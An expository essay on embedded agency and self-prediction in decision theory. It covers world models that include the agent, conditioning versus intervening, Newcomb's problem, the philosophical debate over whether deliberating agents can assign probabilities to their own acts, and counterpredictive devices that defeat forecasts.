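# Agents that are uncertain about their own choices

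## What a world model says about the agent that uses it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects to result from them, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Those expectations make up its world model. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 treated intelligence as building an internal model of reality that can be used to predict events before acting. Machine learning has since adopted the term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal model of the hidden state of an environment, of how observations arise from that state, and of how the state changes when the agent acts.

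In that definition, the agent's actions are inputs. The model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action, but not which action it will take. That is often enough. But the agent is part of the world, so a full forecast of the world includes the agent's own actions. An agent with such a forecast has beliefs about its choices while it is still making them. If those beliefs are too firm, the standard way of comparing options stops working.

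### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect, so her choice of action is one more fact about that environment.

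The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans for the greatest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI also considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI.

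Some real systems can fairly be described as standing outside their environment. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) grant that this description fits a program playing chess or go. It fits badly when the environment contains information about the agent, for instance because another machine runs the same code, or when the agent has to check and repair its own workings. Such an embedded agent also can't model its environment exactly, because the model would have to include an exact model of the agent, as big as the agent itself. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Emmy is in this situation, so she can have only a rough picture of herself and will have some uncertainty about her own conduct.

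### History, policy and world model

A history h records the interaction so far: an action, what the environment sent back, the next action, and so on. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. Alexei needs one part of a world model, P(e | h, a), which is the probability of observing e after history h if the action is a. Emmy's world model has a second part, P(a | h), which is the probability that she herself will do a. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this second part the self-model. Multiplying the two parts gives a forecast of the whole stream of actions and observations.

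That forecast can differ greatly from knowledge of the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, the other leaves it as it is, and after either one the agent gets a noisy observation of which side is up. An agent that leaves the coin alone a hundred times gets a hundred observations of the same side and becomes nearly sure which it is. Because such a run can always go on longer, a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. If a fixed controller chooses the actions and never leaves the coin alone more than twice before tossing it again, the joint model of controller and coin needs only five states.

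Those five states are enough to forecast everything that will happen, but they include no entry for leaving the coin a third time. When Baltieri and colleagues extract a model of the coin alone from the joint model, it returns a failure symbol for any action that the controller has no chance of taking. This doesn't affect a spectator's forecasts, but it means the controller can't use the extracted model to work out whether a third look would be worthwhile.

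Wondering whether something would pay is, in decision theory, a matter of expected utility. Utility, u(e), is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(e | a) × u(e)

The Σ means a sum over all the outcomes e. The agent computes this sum for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Its choice depends on what "given the action" means.

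### A $5 bill and a $10 bill

Suppose that an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cannot take both, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this case because the right answer is so plain. Probability theory has a ready definition for the term in the formula:

P(e | a) = P(e and a) / P(a)

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to taking the $5 and 0.4 to taking the $10. It is sure that taking the $10 leaves it with $10, so "takes the $10 and has $10" also gets 0.4. The expected value of taking the $10 is therefore $10 × 0.4/0.4 = $10. The result would be the same if the probability of taking the $10 were 0.001 instead of 0.4.

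If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to both "takes the $10" and "takes the $10 and has $10". The expected value of taking the $5 is $5 × 1/1 = $5, but the expected value of taking the $10 is $10 × 0/0, which is undefined.

If an agent assigns probability zero to taking the $10, the expected value of taking it is undefined, not low. Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so the agent's probabilities fit "if I take the ten, I have ten dollars" and "if I take the ten, I have nothing" equally well. An agent that assumed the second would take the $5 and never discover its mistake, because it would never test the belief.

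An agent's certainty about its own action can also be justified. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so an accurate enough description of that world gives every other action probability zero. With this method, an agent that knew itself perfectly could evaluate only the action it was going to take.

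One way to avoid the division by zero is to require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, as Everitt and colleagues do. Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar condition, which they call "grain of uncertainty". They observe that it is easy to meet, because the agent only needs to include one hypothesis in which everything happens at random. But the model is then slightly wrong about the agent, as Everitt and colleagues concede of their own set-up, where the policy is deterministic and the model treats every action as possible.

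Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this addresses the underlying problem. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit it. To apply this to the two bills with invented figures, suppose the agent expects to take the $5, thinks that only damaged circuits would make it take the $10, and expects the repair to cost $8. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects to end up with $2, so it takes the $5, as it expected to. No action has zero probability, but the ranking is still wrong because the repair bill is caused by the cosmic ray, not by taking the $10.

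### Conditioning and intervening

What misled that agent was treating its action as news. This is conditioning: on the supposition that it takes the $10, the agent revises its beliefs about everything of which the action would be a sign, damaged circuits included. Intervening treats the action as set from outside. The agent keeps its beliefs about whatever came before the action and works out only what follows from it. In the formal version, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one draws the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, deletes the arrows that lead into the action, and fixes the action by hand. The notation is do(a). If s stands for the hidden facts in the background, the two calculations differ in a single term:

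Conditioning: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

Intervening: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

Here the sum runs over the possible hidden facts. Under intervention, the chance of damaged circuits is the same whichever bill the agent considers taking. The expected repair cost is therefore the same, so the expected value of taking the $10 bill is $5 higher.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory calculates expected utility by conditioning on each action, so it chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, whereas one that follows causal decision theory calculates it by intervening, so it chooses the action with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes the auspicious act from the efficacious one, and adds that they are often the same.

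They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

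The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction. If the agent conditions on its choice, the opaque box alone is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and both boxes are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. If it intervenes instead, it treats the contents as a hidden fact that its choice cannot affect. An agent who thinks it as likely as not that the million is there then values one box at 500,000 and two at 501,000, and the gap is 1,000 at any other probability too. Defenders of taking one box point to the people who did so and became rich. Defenders of taking both reply that the million was already there for those people, who could have had another thousand dollars. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent one.

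Intervening has an advantage unrelated to predictors when an agent is certain of its own action. The formula never divides by the probability of an action, so the $10 can keep its value of $10 even when the agent is sure to leave it. But the agent still needs the term P(e | s, a), and because it cannot condition on an action of probability zero, it has to get that term from the causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has explained how to draw that graph for an embedded agent. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors and no item called "the action", and a coarser one may leave out things that matter, such as a choice that takes so much computing that the machine overheats. The large predictive models now in use are also a practical obstacle, because they estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. This is partly why Meulemans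 and colleagues build their theory on conditioning.

### The present act, later acts and the policy

An agent that asks "What will I do?" may be asking about the act it is choosing now, the acts it will choose later, or the policy that produces them all. It can know one of these without knowing the others. If the $10 bill happens to be on the right, the policies "take the larger bill" and "take the bill on the right" lead to the same act today, so an agent that knows its act may still not know which policy it is following. An agent that knows its policy may also be unable to predict its act, either because the policy involves a coin toss or because the agent has not yet worked out what the policy implies.

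Uncertainty about the present act is unusual because the agent needs it to compare its options, and the comparison then ends it. If the agent is already certain what it will do, the values of its other options are undefined. If it gives those options only a token probability, their values may describe what happens when a malfunction, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, makes the agent take them, rather than what happens when it chooses them.

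An agent also needs to predict its own later actions accurately. Suppose it can take $6 now, or pay $2 to open a case containing a $10 bill and a $5 bill and then choose one. Opening the case is worth $8 if it will take the ten and $3 if it will take the five. A wrong forecast can therefore lead it to the worse option, while an agent that is certain of its choice, and right, can value the case exactly. Everitt and colleagues trace time inconsistency to such wrong forecasts. A time-inconsistent agent plans one action and later takes another, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is prone to this because the steps it cares about shift as time passes, whereas an agent that cares about a fixed period, up to a set final step, is not.

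A policy is strange evidence because it includes choices for histories that will never occur. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next act pays the doctor. An agent that conditions on its whole policy doesn't pay, because its policy is not to pet a kitten and it concludes from this that it is probably healthy, even though no kitten has appeared. They prove that the distinction makes no difference for an agent that intervenes. Zero probabilities are a problem here too, since a policy for an endless future typically has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues can condition on policies only because they give their agents a finite lifetime.

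An agent can also treat its policy as something to learn. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people similarly plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Unlike an ordinary environment, a policy that consults the agent's beliefs depends on what the agent believed at the start. Meulemans and colleagues note that changing the initial probabilities changes the policy, and therefore the truth that the agent is trying to learn. MIRI compares this kind of difficulty to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

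## Can an agent assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between?

The agent with the two bills went wrong when its probability for taking the $10 fell to zero. One remedy is to keep such probabilities above zero. A more drastic one is to give the agent no act credences, meaning no probabilities for the options it is choosing between now. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent can still have credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, about the weather, other people's choices and its own choices next week.

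Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis.

### Spohn's version and Levi's

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed the strong thesis as a rule for modeling decisions. An adequate model contains no probabilities for acts, where an act is whatever the model treats as entirely under the agent's control. Going from one place to another is an act if the model leaves out possible hindrances. If the model includes each step and what might interrupt it, the agent can be unsure of arriving. Spohn also considers someone who says they are very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. On Spohn's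 reading, this person doubts that shorts will ever be the best choice, since that would take a warm spell or a large bribe, and the remark is out of place once they are deciding what to wear.

Levi's thesis concerns what the agent itself should believe. He calls whatever the agent's full beliefs leave open a serious possibility. An option the agent is certain it won't take is not a serious possibility, so Levi holds that the agent can't choose it. Spohn has reservations about treating full belief in this way. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi adds that he and Spohn both think an agent's credences about its own acts would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect on the choice, but that neither thinks an agent with such credences must be incoherent. Levi also allows credences about choices the agent will make later. In *The no probabilities for acts-principle*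 (2005), Ledwig argues that Spohn's rule, too, is best read as covering only acts the agent can perform now.

Even so, the rule spreads. Spohn points out that an agent without a probability for an act H can't have one for any event E that it thinks depends on H, because the second would fix the first:

P(H) = [P(E) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) − P(E | not H)]

*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016), the fullest attack on the thesis, describes a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he gives probability 0.3 to her worrying, he must also give 0.3 to going to Iraq. The thesis therefore rules out his assigning any probability to her worrying while he deliberates.

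The strong thesis also removes the denominator from the usual definition of conditional probability. Its defenders can treat conditional probabilities as basic. An agent can then be sure that it will have $10 if it takes the $10 bill, without assigning a probability to taking it. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, thought this was possible, and so does Hájek, for reasons unrelated to the thesis. Rabinowicz suggests requiring only that the agent could assign the missing probabilities consistently. That keeps the value of taking the $10 defined but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

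### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's most concrete argument begins with the usual way of measuring credences. Someone who will pay at most $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains has a betting rate of 0.7, the ratio of price to prize, and so a credence of 0.7 in rain. If an agent has a credence in its own act, it should also have a betting rate for that act.

Suppose that option A is worth 10 to the agent and option B is worth 9. A bookmaker offers a bet on B that costs 6 and pays 10 if the agent does B, for a net gain of 4. The agent now has four courses open to it:

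| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 9 |
| Take the bet on B | 4 | 13 |

Suppose option A is worth 10 to an agent and option B is worth 9, and the agent is offered a bet that costs 6 and pays 10 if it does B. Its best choice is to take the bet and do B, whether its credence in doing B was 0.1 or 0.5. With the same credences in rain, it should refuse the same bet on rain, because the ticket would be worth only 1 or 5. If the bet on B instead costs 0.6 and pays 1, the betting rate is still 0.6, but B with the bet is worth only 9.4, so the agent refuses the bet and does A. The agent takes a bet on B only if the net gain exceeds 1, the difference in value between A and B. We therefore can't infer a betting rate for B from the agent's choices, and if a credence is a betting rate, the agent has no credence in B either.

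Rabinowicz objects that the agent must be sure of following through. If it takes the bet and then does A, it ends up with 4. The bet beats a guaranteed 10 only if the agent is more than two-thirds confident that it will do B after betting, because 13 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 10. So the agent's confidence about its own conduct matters, and Spohn's argument requires it to be certain. This is awkward for Spohn, because even the weak thesis rules out an agent being certain of what it will do. An agent has that certainty if it is certain of acting rationally and can work out what is rational.

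Levi replies that an agent who is deciding cannot have such doubts, because "take the bet and do B" is one of the four options, and an agent is sure that choosing an option will bring it about. Someone who wonders whether they will do B after taking the bet is waiting to see what happens rather than deciding.

Levi seems right about that, but Rabinowicz doesn't need to deny it. He accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, because offering a bet on an option changes how likely the agent is to choose it. But he denies that credences are the same as betting rates. Hájek does too, and gives the example of a man who is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight until someone offers him a million dollars for doing so. The offer keeps him awake, so it can't be used to measure the credence he had before it came. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory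 who answered Levi in 2002, likewise concluded that act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent, as Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*.

The argument may also rule out too much. A bet on what the agent will do next week gives it a reason to do that thing, so the agent would seem to have no credences about its later acts either. Rabinowicz considers a bet that the agent forgets immediately after placing it. The forgotten bet can't influence next week's choice, so the agent can have a credence about that choice after all. But this doesn't work for an act that the agent chooses at the same moment as the bet, because the agent has no time to forget the bet.

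For present acts, Rabinowicz proposes another device. The agent agrees to a bet on B without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell, and has no idea which is more likely. Suppose that its credence in B is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1, so an agent that judges the deal by its worst case will refuse. Both sides are worth 0 only at a price of 7, so the one price the agent accepts reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that any hint about which side the agent will be on would again give it a motive to do B or avoid it. The device shows that act credences can have some link to betting, but it is not a practical way to measure them.

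### Levi's argument that rational choice would rule nothing out

Levi also uses the bets to argue that act credences would leave the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. An agent that prefers A to B loses nothing by paying 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if it does A, as long as it then does A. It should therefore accept any price up to the full prize, which makes its betting rate 1 for A and 0 for B. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will do A. B is then no longer a serious possibility, and by Levi's weak thesis it is no longer available. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so an agent's available options would always be just those that the principles permit. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he gives up act credences because he thinks the principles should sometimes rule out something the agent could have done.

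Hájek rejects the step from betting rates to credences here too, and also doubts the rest of the argument. A rational agent doesn't have to be certain that it will choose rationally, and its evidence will seldom justify such certainty. Even an agent that is certain of choosing rationally may not yet know which option is rational, because it is still deliberating to find that out. If Levi has in mind an ideal reasoner that sees the answer at once, then that reasoner doesn't deliberate, because its rationality leaves it nothing to work out. Hájek also questions whether being certain of one choice makes the others unavailable, since a diner who is certain of ordering the red wine can still order the white.

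The most damaging objection to Levi's argument is that an agent may not yet know what it will conclude, because this applies to every agent that needs time to think. Such an agent can be confident in its own judgement but uncertain what it will conclude, and nothing in Levi's argument shows that it can't express that uncertainty as a probability.

### Does an act credence have any work to do?

Spohn has a simpler argument, which Hájek counts among the most interesting for the thesis. An agent ranks its options by what it expects to result from each and how much it wants those results. It then takes the top option, however likely it was to do so. The probability of the act doesn't affect the ranking or the choice, so nobody could infer it from the agent's choices or preferences. A model of a decision is meant to capture only the beliefs and desires that show in them, so it should leave out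 probabilities for acts.

Rabinowicz answers that a belief can be useless in deliberation without being harmful. If an agent had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, it still has that evidence when it starts to deliberate, so he sees no reason for it to drop the conclusion. The credence might even save effort, since an agent has little reason to think long about an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to take. He adds that some deliberation may consist of act credences and preferences adjusting to each other.

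Hájek points out other uses for act credences. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, read literally, divides by them. Game theory also uses them. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act on signals, and on the standard account each knows the probabilities of everyone's actions, including their own. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player allows for a small chance that any player, themselves included, will make the wrong move by mistake. The thesis that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own options also conflicts with the rule that credences should match known chances. A diner who chooses between two wines by tossing a fair coin should surely give each wine a probability of one half.

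Some of these uses are easier to give up than others. Evidential decision theory can work with conditional probabilities taken as basic, and according to Rabinowicz, much of game theory can work if players believe only that the other players are rational. He doesn't know how to rescue the best-known argument for correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann published in 1987. In that argument, all players share a probability distribution over everyone's actions, including their own. Levi takes this as a reason to be suspicious of Aumann's argument.

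Hájek's more basic reply is that a credence can exist without helping to rank options. Following the philosopher Edward Elliott, he compares such a credence to a desire for rain. People plainly have such desires, even though standard decision theory makes no use of them when nothing they do affects the rain. Most of these objections don't refute Spohn's premise about ranking. But the premise supports only a rule about what to put in a model of choice, and an agent may have beliefs that the model doesn't need.

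Joyce thinks an agent can't do without credences about its own acts. To see an act as under its control, the agent must believe that it will do the act if it decides to. For Joyce, the decision itself works through a belief, "I am deciding to do A", which grows stronger as A comes to look better and makes itself true. An agent that has a probability for its decision and believes the decision will take effect also has a probability for the act. Joyce still agrees with Spohn that act credences never justify an act, and he regards the reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" as always fallacious. He calls act credences epiphenomena, the word Levi uses to dismiss them.

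### Agency and the transparency of one's own mind

Many people accept the thesis because of an argument about freedom. They hold that deliberating means treating oneself as someone who can act on reasons, that predicting oneself means treating oneself as an object moved by causes, and that nobody can do both at once. Hájek replies that onlookers predict other people's choices all the time without denying that those people are agents, and that everyone does the same with their own future choices. Huw Price has argued instead that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek thinks the agent is, if anything, better informed than others, because it can remember its past choices as well as they can and notices its own inclinations before they do. He therefore sees no reason why the agent alone should lack a credence about what it will choose.

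Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. A woman who is asked whether she believes that it is raining looks out of the window instead of examining her mind. The question about her belief is transparent, in the sense that she answers it by answering the question about the rain. "What am I going to do?" is transparent in the same way, because she answers it by considering what to do. She may well end up knowing her action better than any onlooker, but she knows it by deciding. While she is deciding, she has set aside inferring her action from evidence about herself. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. To a guest who is still making up his mind, the second question only repeats the first.

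Hájek and Rabinowicz both object that the thesis makes credences vanish for no reason. A woman assigns probability 0.5 in the afternoon to ordering red wine, has no credence while she reads the menu, and is sure once she has chosen. On the standard view, credences change only in response to evidence, and starting to choose from a menu is not evidence. Liu and Price compare her to a detective who was 75 per cent confident at noon that the butler did it, learned something new over lunch and is still thinking it over. Reporting the detective's credence as 75 per cent would be misleading because she is between credences, and any reasoner that takes time to think will have such gaps. The comparison is imperfect because the detective, unlike the diner, has new evidence. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it.

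They also concede that the thesis fails on a loose enough reading of its terms. A man might carry a phone that predicts his orders from his past bookings, and if the man and the phone together count as the agent, that agent has act credences. Liu and Price reserve the word "agent" for whoever takes responsibility for the decision, which excludes the phone. The self-model in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues also supplies a probability for the agent's next action, whether or not the agent is still choosing. One can describe this self-model as the agent's own opinion or as a separate forecaster, like the phone.

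Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek wins most of these exchanges but misses what makes the thesis attractive. In a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, a woman who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence. Vavova compares her with a runner who never gives up but can get a place only by winning a lottery with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first woman would be mistaken to think of her chances as the lottery runner does, because she can decide not to give up. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She suggests that the woman's credence in failing might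 be lower than the statistics imply, or that the statistics are weaker evidence when the outcome is up to her. She does not work out either suggestion formally, and the first breaks the rule that credences should match known chances.

### A job offer, a cigarette and a forecast

A person may be nearly sure what she will do without having decided. Hájek imagines someone weighing offers from two universities over a long period. When one dean adds $10,000 to the salary, it is natural to say that she has become more likely to accept that offer, though she is still deliberating. She may also need to know how likely she is to accept. If she has to decide today whether to renew her lease but won't settle on the job until next month, the value of the lease depends on how likely she is to move. Levi can allow her that credence, since the job is a later choice. If she has to settle both today, she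 can compare whole packages, such as taking the distant job and dropping the lease, and needs no probability for either part. Levi's thesis therefore causes her few practical problems, but only because it now applies to very little of what people ordinarily call deliberating.

A smoker who is trying to quit needs credences about later acts, which Levi permits, so the case is only an apparent counterexample. Vavova observes that a smoker who ignores the usual failure rate may try to quit with no support and so make failure certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying off cigarettes is worth 100, a relapse is worth −10, and the time and trouble of joining a support group is worth −15. The smoker has a 10 per cent chance of staying off alone and a 40 per cent chance with the group. Quitting alone is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and quitting with the group is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6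 × 10 − 15 = 19. If the smoker treats "never smoke again" as an option to be chosen outright, quitting alone appears to be worth 100 and the group only 85, so the group looks like a waste. This is a mistake because the smoker can't choose years of not smoking now, only whether to join the group. The marathon is similar. Both cases show how harmful it would be to ban all self-prediction, but they don't refute the narrower thesis about present acts.

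The view that an agent cannot assign probabilities to her own options is harder to defend when she has a reliable forecast. Suppose a forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time tells a diner, before she has chosen, that she will order the white wine. Hájek thinks she should defer to a known expert about her own choice as she would about anything else, and so have a credence of 0.95. Levi and Spohn must say that she has no credence about it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because they can create evidence that outweighs whatever they had before. If she decides on the red, her decision is better evidence than the forecast. That seems right about the moment of decision, but it is less clear that she can ignore the forecast before then, when she has created no such evidence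 and a friend asks what she is likely to drink. Even so, 0.95 may be the wrong figure if the forecaster's record comes from people who never heard their forecasts. Her credence, whatever it should be, gives her no reason to prefer the white.

### Which disagreements are about words

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about vocabulary. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so for him an agent that is making up its mind is also predicting what it will do, whereas Levi counts only opinions based on evidence as predictions. Both accept that a deliberating agent may set aside the evidence about what it is likely to do. Much of the dispute over betting is also about vocabulary. Everyone agrees that betting rates don't measure an agent's credences about the options it is currently choosing between, but they disagree about whether anything else counts as a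 credence.

Hájek and the others disagree about how evidence should affect what the diner believes about her own choice. Hájek's view implies that when she hears the forecast, she ought to believe it to the degree that its record supports. Joyce's view leaves her free not to, and Liu and Price go further, holding that such evidence is irrelevant while she deliberates.

The other substantive question is whether some standard decision problems make sense if an agent has no probabilities for its own choices. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks the million is as likely as not to be there, and that its chance is 0.95 given one box and 0.05 given two. Spohn's formula then gives the agent a probability for its own choice, P(one box) = (0.5 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.5. A causal decision theorist doesn't need the unconditional probability of the million, because the $1,000 advantage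 of taking both boxes doesn't depend on it. An evidential decision theorist needs only the chance of the million given each choice, but Levi objects that the story doesn't supply that chance. A predictor's reliability, as he understands it, is the probability that people do what it predicted. To get from this to the probability that it predicted what they do, the agent must also know how often it makes each prediction. Suppose that 95 per cent of its predictions of each kind come true. If it predicts one box half the time, 95 per cent of the people who take one box find the million. If it predicts one box only once in a hundred times, about 16 per cent of them do, and the expected value of taking one box falls from $950,000 to about $161,000. An agent that supplies the missing frequency for its own case has given its own choice a probability. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a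 proper decision problem for an agent without such probabilities, and that it can't be used to choose between evidential and causal decision theory.

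## Choices that change once they are predicted

A diner who hears a forecast that she will order the white wine can still order it, or she can order the red to prove the forecaster wrong. If she does the opposite of every forecast she hears, no forecast she hears before ordering can be correct, however much the forecaster knows about her.

### A box that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives the simple example of a box with a green light and a red light. When someone tells the box which light it will flash, it flashes the other. If green is 1 and red is 0, a forecast of x makes the box output 1 − x, so the forecast is correct only if x = 1 − x. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation, so any forecast the box is told will be wrong.

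Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method Georg Cantor used. Given a list of sequences, he constructed a new one that differs from the first sequence in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on down the diagonal. Alan Turing used the same method to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. One can also write a program that predicts its own output and then returns something else.

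More knowledge or computing power can't make a prediction correct if the prediction itself triggers the opposite outcome. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a predictor that knows every law of physics, knows how the device it must predict works and has unlimited computing power. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to say which bulb will be lit at noon. A simple circuit detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb.

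Askell (2019) explains in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that, according to the argument, three claims cannot all be true: one process correctly predicts every process, another always departs from the prediction it receives, and someone has connected the two. Logic alone doesn't settle which claim to give up. In Turing's case, mathematicians give up the perfect predictor. In stories about a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather before his father is conceived, most people conclude that the attempt would fail.

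### What a forecaster can still get right

The box is easy to predict for anyone whose prediction doesn't affect it. An onlooker who sees the predictor press the blue button at 11:59 knows that the red bulb will be lit at noon. The predictor knows this too, but it can't make its button press match the bulb. Askell's example is Bob, a rebel who defies any forecast he sees. A machine predicts his choices with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions.

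A more powerful forecaster has an advantage only if it doesn't have to announce its forecast. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version without an announcement, in which the agent has the same information as the forecaster, works out the forecast itself and does the opposite. Ismael notes that this version raises questions about speed of calculation. If the forecaster is too complex for the agent to simulate in time, the agent can't work out which forecast to defy, and the forecast may be correct.

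The argument sometimes fails for forecasts given as probabilities as well. Suppose Bob refrains from an act if the forecast gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more, and otherwise does it. If the machine announces 50 per cent, his actual chance of acting is 0, and if it announces 49 per cent, his chance is 1. Any announcement is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, but only because Bob switches suddenly. If he instead responds to an announced probability p by acting with probability 1 − p, an announcement of 50 per cent is correct. At least one announcement is correct whenever Bob's chance of acting varies with the announced probability without any jumps, because an unbroken curve across the range from 0 to 1 must meet the line on which the announced and actual probabilities are equal. Reflective oracles, which are idealised devices for answering questions about programs that may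 consult the same device, avoid contradiction by randomising in a similar way.

### Popper, MacKay and determinism

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. The paradox of predictability arises when this intelligence has to tell the box its prediction. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws fix which light will flash, so it seems that the intelligence should be able to say which, but whatever it tells the box will be wrong.

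Karl Popper raised the problem in 1950. According to Takács, Popper saw two obstacles to a physical system predicting itself. The first is that a predictor that interacts with the system it is predicting affects that system's future, so it has to predict its own behaviour too. The second comes from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. Takács defends a version of this conclusion, but only by taking determinism to mean that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event. Determinism more usually means that the past and the laws of nature leave open only one future. The box is compatible with that, because every step in its working can be determined.

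The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a forecast can be binding for onlookers without being binding for the person it describes. *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice* (Feucht, 1999) sets out the reasoning. Suppose onlookers work out from the state of a woman's brain what she will do. If she comes to believe their forecast, her brain changes, and the forecast no longer describes her. They could instead make a forecast that allows for the effect of her believing it. That forecast is correct if she believes it, but if she doesn't, it doesn't describe her, and she makes no mistake in rejecting it. So there is no forecast that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

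This is convincing for a forecast of her complete brain state, which any new belief alters, but less so for a forecast of her dinner. If she would order the white wine whether or not she believed the forecast, she would be right to believe it and wrong not to. Feucht objects that a complete deterministic forecast would also cover whether she believes it, and that a forecast that includes her believing it can be consistent.

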